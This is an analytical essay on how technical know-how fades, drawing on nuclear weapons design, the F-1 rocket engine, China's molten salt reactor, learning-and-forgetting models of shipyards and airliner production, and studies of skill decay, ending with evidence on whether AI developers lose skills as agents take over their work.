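In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". In the version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they suggest that a gap of about two generations might be enough. A government could still build weapons after that, but its engineers would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

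By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb well, but the first bomb designers badly underestimated the work needed to build one. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was in engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making detonators fire at almost the same instant.

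MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the US weapons laboratories. The designers said that computer models left out some of the physics and that they needed experienced judgment to know when to trust a result. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress judgment, but neither the minority who favored a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that judgment was important.

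The Soviet Union came closest to testing whether documents were enough. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviets, gave them a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Nobody from the American project joined the Soviet one. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, decided to copy the American bomb because it was safer than relying on his own team's design. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, even though Stalin gave it top priority. Khariton said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, but it gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

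Those four years included building an industry to produce plutonium, so they don't show how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, which also affects their example of Iraq. Iraq bought furnaces, computer programs and precision equipment but still had no bomb by 1991. They blame a shortage of skilled people, but they also point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and that Iraq had not produced enough nuclear material for even one weapon by the time of the Gulf War.

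The successful nuclear weapons programs are harder to fit into the argument. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all seem to have worked, though only Britain had extensive personal contact with an earlier team. Countries can evidently build a bomb without such contact if they are willing to spend enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, calling it reinvention, and list several things that would make it easier. Later teams know that a bomb is possible. Engineers in the nuclear power industry understand how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium, and makers of armor-piercing weapons know how to shape a blast. A crude bomb might also need much less skill than the ones the laboratories designed.

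How far a technology has been uninvented depends on how much time and effort a country would need to rebuild it. Keeping nuclear weapons hard to rebuild would require more than letting their designers retire. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with removing its materials and institutions.

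### Taking apart a moon rocket engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that sent astronauts to the Moon. NASA kept the design documents, but they did not fully describe the finished engines. Working under intense deadline pressure, engineers had changed parts after testing them, and each engine had quirks that nobody documented.

Much of the missing information concerned work done by hand, including the welders' skill, which the drawings could not convey. R. H. Coates, a NASA engineer, called the old engines "hand-made machines" and was struck by their thousands of complex welds (Ars Technica, *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life*, 2013, quoted on a pilots' forum by mnewbery in *How NASA brought F-1 engine back to life*, 2013).

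In 2012 and 2013, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took F-1 engines apart to see what they could use in a new rocket. According to NASA, most of the team were born after the engines last flew. They concentrated on the gas generator, which burns a little of the fuel to drive the pumps that feed the engine. According to *Blast from the Past*, an article on Space.com, the engineers scanned the part with structured light, which measures an object's shape, and turned the scans into three-dimensional computer drawings.

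The surviving F-1 hardware gave engineers the exact shape of a finished part, including any changes that had never reached the drawings. NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* explains that they also restored a gas generator and fired it on a test stand, where modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. The new measurements were easier to use in computer models than the Apollo-era ones.

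News reports overstated this work when they described it as bringing the engine back to life. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) aptly compares it to a mechanic restoring an antique car. Getting an old car running shows that its parts still work and teaches the mechanic a good deal about them, but it does not show that anyone could build another.

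A better test would have been to make new parts and compare them with the old ones. According to a NASA release reprinted in *NASA Ingenieure starten und testen mächtigen F-1 Antriebs-Motor für SLS-Rakete*, the engineering company Dynetics planned to do this with the gas generator's injector, which sprays in the fuel and oxygen. It also planned to make turbine blades and eventually to test a complete set of pumps with their gas generator. These were steps toward an updated engine, the F-1B. Coates said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* that nobody wanted simply to rebuild the old engine.

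The redesign was sensible, because a modern factory could cast in one piece what the original workers had welded together from many. But it also meant that the engineers never had to find out whether the 1960s documents were good enough to make an F-1. A redesigned part avoids the need for old skills but may introduce new problems, as the cleaner process did with Fogbank.

Rocketdyne, the company that made the F-1, reportedly also recorded what its engineers knew about building it. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* reports that NASA considered reviving the engine for an earlier plan to return to the Moon. It is unclear whether the team at Marshall used Rocketdyne's records. The company's successor, Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, took part in the tests and could have given the team the records, advice from experienced staff, or both. Even if the engineers did use them, the restored gas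 generator is weak evidence of the records' usefulness, because much of the knowledge was already built into the part.

### China and the Oak Ridge reactor

China's experimental reactor in the Gobi Desert is stronger evidence that people can rebuild a technology from documents, because its builders had to make the whole machine. Its fuel is dissolved in hot, liquid salt, while most reactors use solid fuel. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a reactor of this kind from 1965 to 1969 and closed it after it had achieved its aims. The laboratory's reports remained public. "We mastered every technique in the literature," the Chinese project's leader, Xu Hongjie, said in a speech quoted by Nuclear Engineering International.

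In 1970, China started a nuclear power project that first aimed to build a plant based on the Oak Ridge reactor, according to Wikipedia's *TMSR (Chinese reactor project)*. The present program began in 2011 at the Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics, with nearly 100 partners in China. Xu had already led the construction of a large X-ray facility in Shanghai. According to a newspaper headline reproduced by Energy from Thorium (2025), he had worked on the new kind of nuclear power for 16 years, which would put his start around 2009.

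The team spent about seven years preparing, three building the reactor and two getting permission to operate it. World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel* reports that construction began in September 2018 and finished in August 2021, about three years ahead of schedule. The institute received its operating license in June 2023. The public record is less clear about the number of staff and the cost.

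The preparation took longer than the construction because a reactor of this kind needs very pure salt, pumps that can move it, and metal that it will not corrode. Engineers can find an alloy's composition in a 1960s report, but a steelworks today still has to learn to make the alloy, welders have to learn to join it, and the result has to satisfy a regulator. The Chinese team could not use Oak Ridge's suppliers, just as the people restarting Fogbank production could not use Y-12's old factory.

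The team also had to go beyond the reports. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction itself, but when a thorium atom absorbs a neutron, it turns into another element and then, over some weeks, into uranium-233, which can. Oak Ridge ran its reactor partly on uranium-233 made in other reactors. In November 2025 the Shanghai institute announced that it had converted thorium to uranium inside its own reactor. Power Magazine's *China’s Molten Salt Reactor Reaches Thorium-Uranium Conversion Milestone* describes the result as the first experimental data from loading thorium into a liquid-fuel reactor.

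Caixin Global's *China Achieves Breakthrough With Thorium Molten Salt Reactor* (2025) calls it the only operating reactor of its kind in the world. It is designed to produce only two megawatts of heat. Much of the information comes from official announcements, and Power Magazine cautions that details of China's nuclear progress are hard to verify independently. A successful conversion also does not show that the reactor can run reliably for years. The next step may be taking longer than planned. World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten-salt reactor cleared for start up* mentioned a larger reactor producing 373 megawatts of heat by 2030, whereas Caixin Global gives a target of 100 megawatts by 2035.

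The builders may have had help from the original Oak Ridge staff. An engineer who was 25 when the Oak Ridge reactor closed would have been 67 in 2011, so some of the staff were probably still alive. If they helped, the new reactor is weaker evidence than Xu's remark suggests that documents alone are enough.

### What the documents were worth

The rebuilders had very different resources:

| | British laser laboratories | Soviet bomb team | NASA's F-1 team | China's reactor team |
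|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Articles and reports, some deliberately incomplete | Stolen diagram and detailed description | Original design documents | Published Oak Ridge reports |
| Surviving hardware | Working lasers they could visit | None | Several engines | None of their own |
| Living experts | Yes | None from the American project | Possibly, through the manufacturer | Possibly a few |
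| General skill | Experienced physicists | Strong physicists; engineers added later | Practicing rocket engineers | Experienced scientists and a large nuclear industry |
| Time and money | Months; up to about £2,000 for equipment | Four years; top national priority | A short project on one part | Twelve years to a license; a state program |
| Result | Working lasers, after several failures | Successful test in 1949 | Restored part fired | Small reactor in operation |

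The documents were most useful for deciding what to try. The Soviet team knew from Fuchs's diagram which design had worked. The Oak Ridge reports gave the Chinese team a design to start from and evidence that such a reactor could run for several years. Such information can help a team avoid dead ends and persuade a government to fund the work. Engineers can also check their own results against old test results, as long as the original team measured the right things.

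Documents were less useful for making things, and the rebuilders had to fill the gaps with their own skill. An archive's usefulness therefore depends on the skills of the people left to read it. China had started developing nuclear power four decades before Xu's program began, so his team could presumably draw on people who already knew about nuclear-grade welding, radiation and safety cases. The same reports would have been much less useful to a country with no nuclear industry. If an organization keeps its files but lets the related trades disappear, it may have nobody who can use the files.

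A large, skilled team might succeed without an archive, as the original designers did, so its success doesn't show how much the archive contributed. By MacKenzie's dates, the United States took about three years to build a bomb with no earlier design to follow. The Soviet Union took four with a stolen description, and Britain took five with scientists who had worked on the original. France also took five, without extensive contact with an earlier team. These countries differed greatly in wealth and urgency, so the dates don't prove that documents were useless, but they don't suggest that documents saved much time either.

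China's reactor descends directly from Oak Ridge's, and the Oak Ridge reports may well have been necessary to build it. But China also spent twelve years and drew on dozens of institutions, so its reactor doesn't show that an archive would be sufficient, which is what an employer deciding whether to rely on one needs to know. A plant that has to replace one failed part within six months can't mount a similar effort.

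An employer could test its archive cheaply before the experts leave by asking a few competent engineers to make one part they have never made, using only its files. A veteran would watch but say nothing until they got stuck. This test would have revealed the laser builders' overlong wire within days, and someone could have added the correct length to the diagram.

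## How fast does an unused capability fade, and does practice preserve it?

Engineers who revive a technology after 40 years have to assume that most of the skill is gone. An employer that stops an activity for a year or two needs a better estimate of how much skill will fade, because it must choose between keeping some staff in practice and retraining people later. Economists have used the hours manufacturers take to build each ship or airplane to estimate how fast they lose skill. Psychologists have tested individuals after weeks or months without practice.

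### A model of organizational forgetting

The economists start from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that each airplane took less labor as the manufacturer built more of them. His estimates led engineers to adopt the rule that labor per plane falls by 20 percent every time the total number built doubles. This rule assumes that a manufacturer never forgets, so a plane it built 20 years ago adds as much to its experience as one it built last month.

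In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed the rule so that old experience gradually loses its value. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, later applied their version to airliners. In its simplest form it has two equations:

knowledge this month = retained share × knowledge last month + units built last month

hours per unit = A × knowledge^(−b)

The first equation measures knowledge in units of output, so a factory with a stock of 100 is as efficient as one that has built 100 units and forgotten nothing. In the second equation, A is a constant and b is the learning exponent, which determines how strongly knowledge reduces the hours per unit. If b is 0.3, doubling the stock cuts those hours by about 19 percent, close to Wright's rule.

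Suppose a factory retains 96 percent of its knowledge each month and builds four units a month. Its stock of knowledge settles at 100, where the four lost each month equal the four gained from building. If the factory then stops for a year, the stock falls to 100 × 0.96¹², or about 61. The next unit takes about 16 percent longer to build than before (0.61^(−0.3) = 1.16).

The hours rise much less than the knowledge falls because a workforce learns the most from its first few units. Raising the stock of knowledge from 61 to 100 units saves less labor than raising it from 1 to 40. A manager who looks only at hours could therefore miss a lot of forgetting in the first year. After ten idle years, less than 1 percent of the stock would be left, and a unit would take more than four times as long as before.

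That last figure is far outside the range the economists observed. The formula also assumes that the factory can always make the product if it spends enough hours. Y-12 could not have made usable Fogbank by spending more hours until someone discovered that the process needed an impurity.

### Wartime shipyards

Argote and her colleagues studied the US shipyards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They concluded that the yards lost about 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge every month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes a later summary by an author named Hidalgo. At those rates, a yard that closed for a year would have kept 3 to 14 percent of what it knew.

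*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) went back to the original records in the US National Archives. Thompson found much slower forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero." Hidalgo summarizes Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 percent a month. The two statements may refer to different versions of Thompson's model, since he tried several forms of the learning curve.

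One of Thompson's improvements was to allow for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard switched to a more complicated ship, its hours per ship would rise, and a researcher who didn't know about the switch could mistake the rise for forgetting.

Economists may also have overestimated how much the yards learned. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of learning changed once he included the yards' investment in equipment. A yard that got faster because it bought better cranes would keep that gain when its workers left. He also found that some of the productivity gain came from lower quality, so hours per ship are an incomplete measure of a yard's capability.

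### Lockheed's TriStar

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, is a better case for studying forgetting because its production rate varied so much. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, at anywhere from 4 to 42 a year. Military orders are usually much steadier, which makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard points out that when production is steady, the same data could fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent rate with some.

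The 112th TriStar took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak with the 181st plane, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

An ordinary learning curve can't explain a rise in hours, and it left about 45 percent of the variation in hours unexplained. Benkard then let experience decay in the model and allowed for the possibility that building one version of the plane taught workers only part of what they needed to build another. These changes cut the unexplained share to about 7 percent. In the revised model, Lockheed retained 96 percent of its experience each month.

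He also estimated a learning exponent of 0.63, about twice the one in the worked example. With that exponent, a year without production would raise hours per plane by 36 percent instead of 16 percent.

This can happen without any individual worker forgetting anything. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers move into better jobs when the company was hiring and displace junior colleagues when it was laying people off. One opening could set off moves in as many as ten jobs, and each person who moved had to learn new work. Workers also rarely repeated some tasks, because a single assembly could take four weeks. Benkard lacked the employment records needed to separate these effects from individual forgetting.

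The launch of a shorter version of the plane, the L-1011-500, complicates the result. An ordinary learning curve with a fixed penalty for every plane built after the launch fits the data almost as well as the forgetting model. Benkard rejects this explanation because the hours had started to rise before the launch, and because the new version took more and more labor for about two years even though Lockheed was building the same mix of planes at an increasing rate. Both points favor forgetting, but they come from one program, in which Lockheed changed its product and its output at about the same time.

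### Was it really forgetting?

In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that economists have overstated the effect. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at Lockheed's competitor McDonnell Douglas and knew how production of its MD-80 airliner had gone. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes their two tests.

The first compared costs before and after strikes. During a strike, supervisors and managers filled in for the absent production workers. At both companies, costs rose slightly around the strike and soon returned to normal. Kleiner and colleagues took this as a sign that individuals had forgotten a little but the organization had lost almost no knowledge.

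The size of that increase contradicts Benkard less than it might seem to. Lockheed's 1977 strike lasted about three months. In his model, three months without production would reduce the stock of experience by 12 percent and raise the hours per plane by only about 8 percent. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with his model, in which regaining half of the loss would take more than a year. But a strike is a poor test of what a company loses through turnover, because strikers come back to the jobs they left, whereas people laid off in a slump may never return.

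In the second test, Kleiner and colleagues added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to a model of production. When an aircraft is grounded, the airline may demand a spare part that the manufacturer has to take from an unfinished plane. The model closely tracked the costs of the MD-80, including a period when costs rose as output increased, leaving little variation that forgetting could explain. For Lockheed's L-1011, the researchers had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so that result is less certain.

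A manager planning a restart needs to know which explanation is right, because keeping experienced workers on the payroll won't fix a shortage of parts. Both problems could occur together, since a long slump may cause suppliers to lose skilled workers too.

The table shows what each estimate would mean for a factory that stopped for a year, with a learning exponent of 0.3 throughout.

| Estimate | Knowledge lost per month | Left after a year | Extra hours per unit |
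|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | 80–182% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, in Hidalgo's summary | 3–6% | 48–69% | 12–25% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 16% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, if the rate is zero | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The early shipyard estimates look too high, since later work with better data produced much lower ones. A loss of up to about 5 percent a month seems a reasonable range for planning. But all these figures come from manufacturers that were still producing. They measure how much less old output counted than recent output, and researchers have to assume that a complete stop would follow the same pattern.

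*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting also affected gains in quality. A supplier could therefore maintain its output while defects slowly returned.

### What individuals lose

An organization can lose skill because experienced people leave or because those who stay get out of practice. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) developed a method for separating the two and applied it to ambulance companies, finding evidence of forgetting and sizable losses of individual skill. If the same is true in other industries, an employer that keeps all its experts could still lose some of their skill.

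Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, measured such losses in a laboratory. He paid people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then brought them back at different times, up to 114 days later. He compared how long they took with how long they would have taken had they kept improving without a break. The amount they had learned and the time away together explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Only 31 people produced usable results, and none had years of experience with the task.

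Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, combined 1,352 results from 457 sources, including recent medical studies that followed people for months or years. Earlier reviews had relied mostly on gaps of days or weeks. Tatel counted only skills that involve movement, which excludes reciting the steps of a procedure, so the results are more relevant to welding or machining than to checking a reactor design.

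On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular practice. Speed fell by 0.06 a month, as did measures that combined speed and accuracy. Over longer periods, these declines add up as follows.

| Additional time without regular practice | Loss of accuracy | Loss of speed, or of speed and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 0.72 |
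| 24 months | 1.92 | 1.44 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.96 standard deviations would put a typical person below about 83 percent of those who have just finished training. The loss can't continue at this rate forever. Tatel estimates that people lose everything they gained in initial training after one to two and a half years.

The averages cover very different jobs. Tatel found that the rate of decline may depend on the type and complexity of the task, the instructions people received, and whether they had occasional chances to perform the task. A plant should therefore test its own staff on its own tasks before setting a schedule for refresher training.

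Most of these studies followed recent learners, and a machinist with 30 years at the lathe may lose skill more slowly. But the people who replace retiring experts are usually more like these learners. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying, so a hospital could not have judged their competence from their certificates alone.

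Studies of working doctors suggest that practice helps. In one, doctors' skill correlated at 0.60 with how often they used it. Hospitals that perform a procedure more often also tend to do it better. But good surgeons attract more patients, so skill may also lead to practice. Refresher training doesn't always restore lost skills. Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple exercises often failed to restore them.

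Tatel also warns that researchers can confuse remembering with relearning. Someone who fails the first attempt and succeeds on the fourth has forgotten the skill but can recover it quickly. That is enough for a welder who can practice on scrap metal before starting the real job, but not for an operator who gets only one attempt in an emergency.

### How much practice would be enough?

The forgetting model gives a rough idea of how much an organization gains by staying in practice. The factory in the first example has a stock of 100 and makes four units a month. If nobody needs its product any longer, it can stop production or continue to make one unit a month.

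| Time since the change | Stock if it stops | Extra hours per unit | Stock at one unit a month | Extra hours per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61 | 16% | 71 | 11% |
| 3 years | 23 | 55% | 42 | 30% |
| 10 years | Less than 1 | 335% | 26 | 51% |

Practice makes little difference in the first year. After ten years, the factory that stayed in practice needs about 1.5 times as much labor per unit as before, while the idle one needs more than four times as much.

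Judged by labor alone, the factory would do better to stop production and relearn the work later than to keep practicing. Ten years of practice would produce 120 unwanted units and take as much labor as the factory once needed for about 163. If it instead stopped for ten years and then went back to four units a month, relearning would take extra labor equivalent to about 68 units. Practice would reduce that to about 32, saving the labor of only about 36 units.

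Practice can still be worthwhile if a slow restart would hold up something more valuable, or if the restart might fail altogether. Both happened with Fogbank. Practice is then like insurance, and its value depends on how likely the organization is to need the product again.

Practice preserves less experience the less it resembles the real job. Benkard estimated that experience building one version of the TriStar counted only about 70 percent as much toward building the other, although Lockheed built both in the same plants. If the factory practiced on a substitute that similar to the real product, its stock of experience would eventually settle at 17.5 instead of 25, and each unit would take about 69 percent more hours than before the cutback.

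A government that stretches out an order to keep a workforce busy should also expect to pay more for each unit. Benkard estimates that if Lockheed had made only one version of the TriStar, it would have needed an average of 373,700 hours per plane at 20 planes a year and 324,600 at 40.

### Exercises for weapons designers

The US government has decided that the ability to develop nuclear weapons is worth this kind of expense. *Chapter 602* of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Department of Energy to run a Stockpile Responsiveness Program that will "continually exercise all capabilities" needed to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. NNSA runs the program for the department.

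The law lists prototypes, flight tests and demonstrations of complete systems as possible exercises. Staff can also plan how they would certify a new weapon without a nuclear test. The program is also meant to pass direct experience from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. Newcomers take a design through several stages themselves, which goes beyond the courses and mentoring the laboratories already offered. The energy and defense departments also practice working together, an ability no designer could preserve alone.

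Scheber and Harvey (2015) argued for such work in *Assessment of U.S. Readiness to Design, Develop and Produce Nuclear Warheads*. They said that the laboratories mostly refurbished old warheads, which used only some of the skills that a new design would require. They also worried that young designers relied too much on simulation codes, which one designer had warned "always lie," and had too few experiments to reveal the codes' errors.

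They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, to strengthen US readiness to make nuclear weapons. But they cite two decades of official and independent studies that found similar weaknesses. Those studies are good evidence that the laboratories were not using some skills, but they don't establish how much ability the staff had lost or how much they would regain through exercises.

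The law requires NNSA to report regularly on the program's status and the money it will need over the next five years. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the defense and energy departments, must then assess whether NNSA's plans support the program's aims, and must suggest improvements. This review isn't independent, because those departments are responsible for the weapons. It also examines only the plans, not the participants' work.

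A stricter check would be a blind comparison of participants and nonparticipants working on the same new problem, like the one Los Alamos could make for its TITANS course. The sections of the law that set up the program and its reviews do not require such a check. The same law does require NNSA to list the skills it would need for an underground nuclear test, assess how ready they are and estimate how long it would take to carry out a test.

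Exercises would also leave some abilities untested. Like the practice at the Nevada site, they can't show whether a new design would explode as predicted. A working prototype doesn't prove that a plant could make hundreds with the materials available years later.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain let its submarine design work decline after finishing the Vanguard class of nuclear missile submarines. By the time it ordered the first Astute-class attack submarines in 1997, many of the experienced designers had left. The first boat joined the Navy in 2010, years late and well over budget. The builder, BAE Systems, had to bring in help from Electric Boat, an American company that had continued to design submarines.

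The long gap in design work probably contributed a good deal to the delay, but the Ministry of Defence had also cut its own technical staff and given the contractor more responsibility for the design, and the designers were using unfamiliar software. As with Fogbank, it is hard to separate the effects of lost skill from those of poor management. Regular design work between the two classes would have kept a team together, but it would not by itself have clarified who was responsible for what.

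The rescue shows that a country can also preserve a capability by relying on an ally that stays in practice. This costs much less than maintaining a second team, if the ally is willing to help and can spare the people. It would be a poor plan if every country with the skill stopped using it at the same time. Secrecy also limits how much foreign help a weapons laboratory could accept.

### Work for its own sake

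One objection to exercises like these is that they create work nobody needs. The laboratories that receive the money have an interest in finding more to practice. Staff may also take less care over a prototype they know will end up in storage, which would make the exercise easier than the real job.

General John Gordon, then head of NNSA, suggested in testimony to Congress in 2002 that the government might sometimes build a few prototype weapons, both to exercise important skills and to have a design ready if it needed one. Scheber and Harvey add that a country able to repair or replace its warheads quickly can keep fewer of them in reserve. The savings from a smaller reserve could pay for part of the practice, but the government would have to trust the exercises enough to give up the spare warheads.

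Gordon's reply answers the charge of waste but raises a different objection, because a prototype that the military might want is a step toward a new nuclear weapon, which many supporters of disarmament hope to prevent. They would have less reason to object to exercises that serve another purpose. The law already allows one kind, in which designers study and build prototypes of foreign weapons to help intelligence agencies understand them. The agencies are real customers who will notice poor work, and the exercises don't add a new design to the US stockpile.

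## Are people losing the skills to develop AI?

AI developers have plenty of work, unlike nuclear weapons designers, who lack practice because governments order so few new weapons. But AI developers now hand much of their work to the AI systems they have built. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, publish figures on how much of this work their systems do. These figures are much less useful for judging whether developers are losing the ability to do the work themselves.

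### The skills, and who uses them now

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, learns from a huge collection of text and other data in a training run that can occupy thousands of processors for months. Staff choose the data, filter out low-quality material and decide how much of each kind to include. During the run, engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall steadily. If it rises sharply, they must determine whether the cause is bad data, a bug or settings that make the model change too much at each step. They also deal with processor failures. Other staff design evaluations, or tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Senior researchers judge which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and when to give up on one.

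A few years ago, people did most of the work of rescuing training runs by hand. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a large language model over about two months. The team restarted the run manually at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, they went back to a saved copy of the model and continued with smaller steps. By 2024, Meta had automated most of its response to breakdowns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults, but engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. They were therefore getting less practice at rescuing runs even before AI could do it for them.

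Since then, AI agents have taken over much of the programming. These are language models that can run code and carry out long tasks step by step. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of code "contributions", according to the company's stock-market filing, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

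The second figure may not be an increase. The first counts only code merged into production, and Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90 percent or more when they included scripts and experimental code. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing does not define a contribution, and several of the company's internal measures lack outside verification. The figures also serve as advertising for a programming tool that Anthropic sells.

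The volume of code has grown too fast for people to read it all closely. Anthropic reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts the average for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, perhaps because a few engineers run very large numbers of agents. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and is now responsible for 4,500 would have to check more than nine lines a minute for an entire eight-hour day. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change at Anthropic, so people may be losing practice at checking code as well as writing it.

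In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the rating scale, which runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least did large parts of a task under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

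By the companies' own accounts, people still do most of the choosing and judging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

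AI is taking over fault diagnosis. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours, compared with the two to three days the company says this would normally have taken. In its filing, Anthropic also says that Claude generates and processes training data and runs automated evaluations. But when Claude agents carried out a whole safety research project in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

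AI models may soon share the work of judging which research direction to take. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But in 127 moments when researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

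Nearly all this evidence comes from what companies decide to publish, a weakness also noted in *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET. The main outside check came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful because it might help other developers speed up. METR was also studying the pace of progress rather than researchers' skills, and that pace can double while researchers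 become less able to work without AI.

### Experts who stay but practice less

Colleagues notice when a specialist retires, but AI researchers who hand more work to agents stay in their jobs and often produce more, so a loss of skill would be easy to miss. The nuclear industry's risk scores wouldn't reflect it either, because they don't include whether people still use what they know.

One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and they realized they had "no idea what I've been up to anymore." Two remarks are too few to show how common these experiences are, and we can't use measurements of how physical skills decay to estimate how fast someone forgets how to debug a training run.

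The experts are still at work, so unlike retirees, they can practice again, teach or take a test. But this helps only with people who learned the job before agents could do it. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae. Its programming agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025, so at least four fifths of the staff have hardly worked at Anthropic without it, though many of them will have learned their trade elsewhere.

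Colleagues may also teach each other less when they can ask an agent. An Anthropic employee called each question put to Claude instead of a colleague "a lost bid for human collaboration." Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took them over. The agents' answers may be just as good, but experts no longer hear about the problems, and newcomers don't see how experts approach them.

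Anthropic had heard similar concerns a year earlier. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. Some said they could now do work outside their specialty. Others feared losing the technical skills needed to check Claude's work, or said junior colleagues came to them with fewer questions. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work.

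The survey is useful for finding out what worries people, but they may be poor judges of their own skills. METR (2026) criticized the small sample and framing of a later Anthropic survey about the use of its models, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

### Two tests of unaided skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who knew the language Python but not Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. All had to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

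The group with the AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average person who worked without AI ahead of about 77 percent of those who had it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which anyone supervising agents needs to be able to do. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

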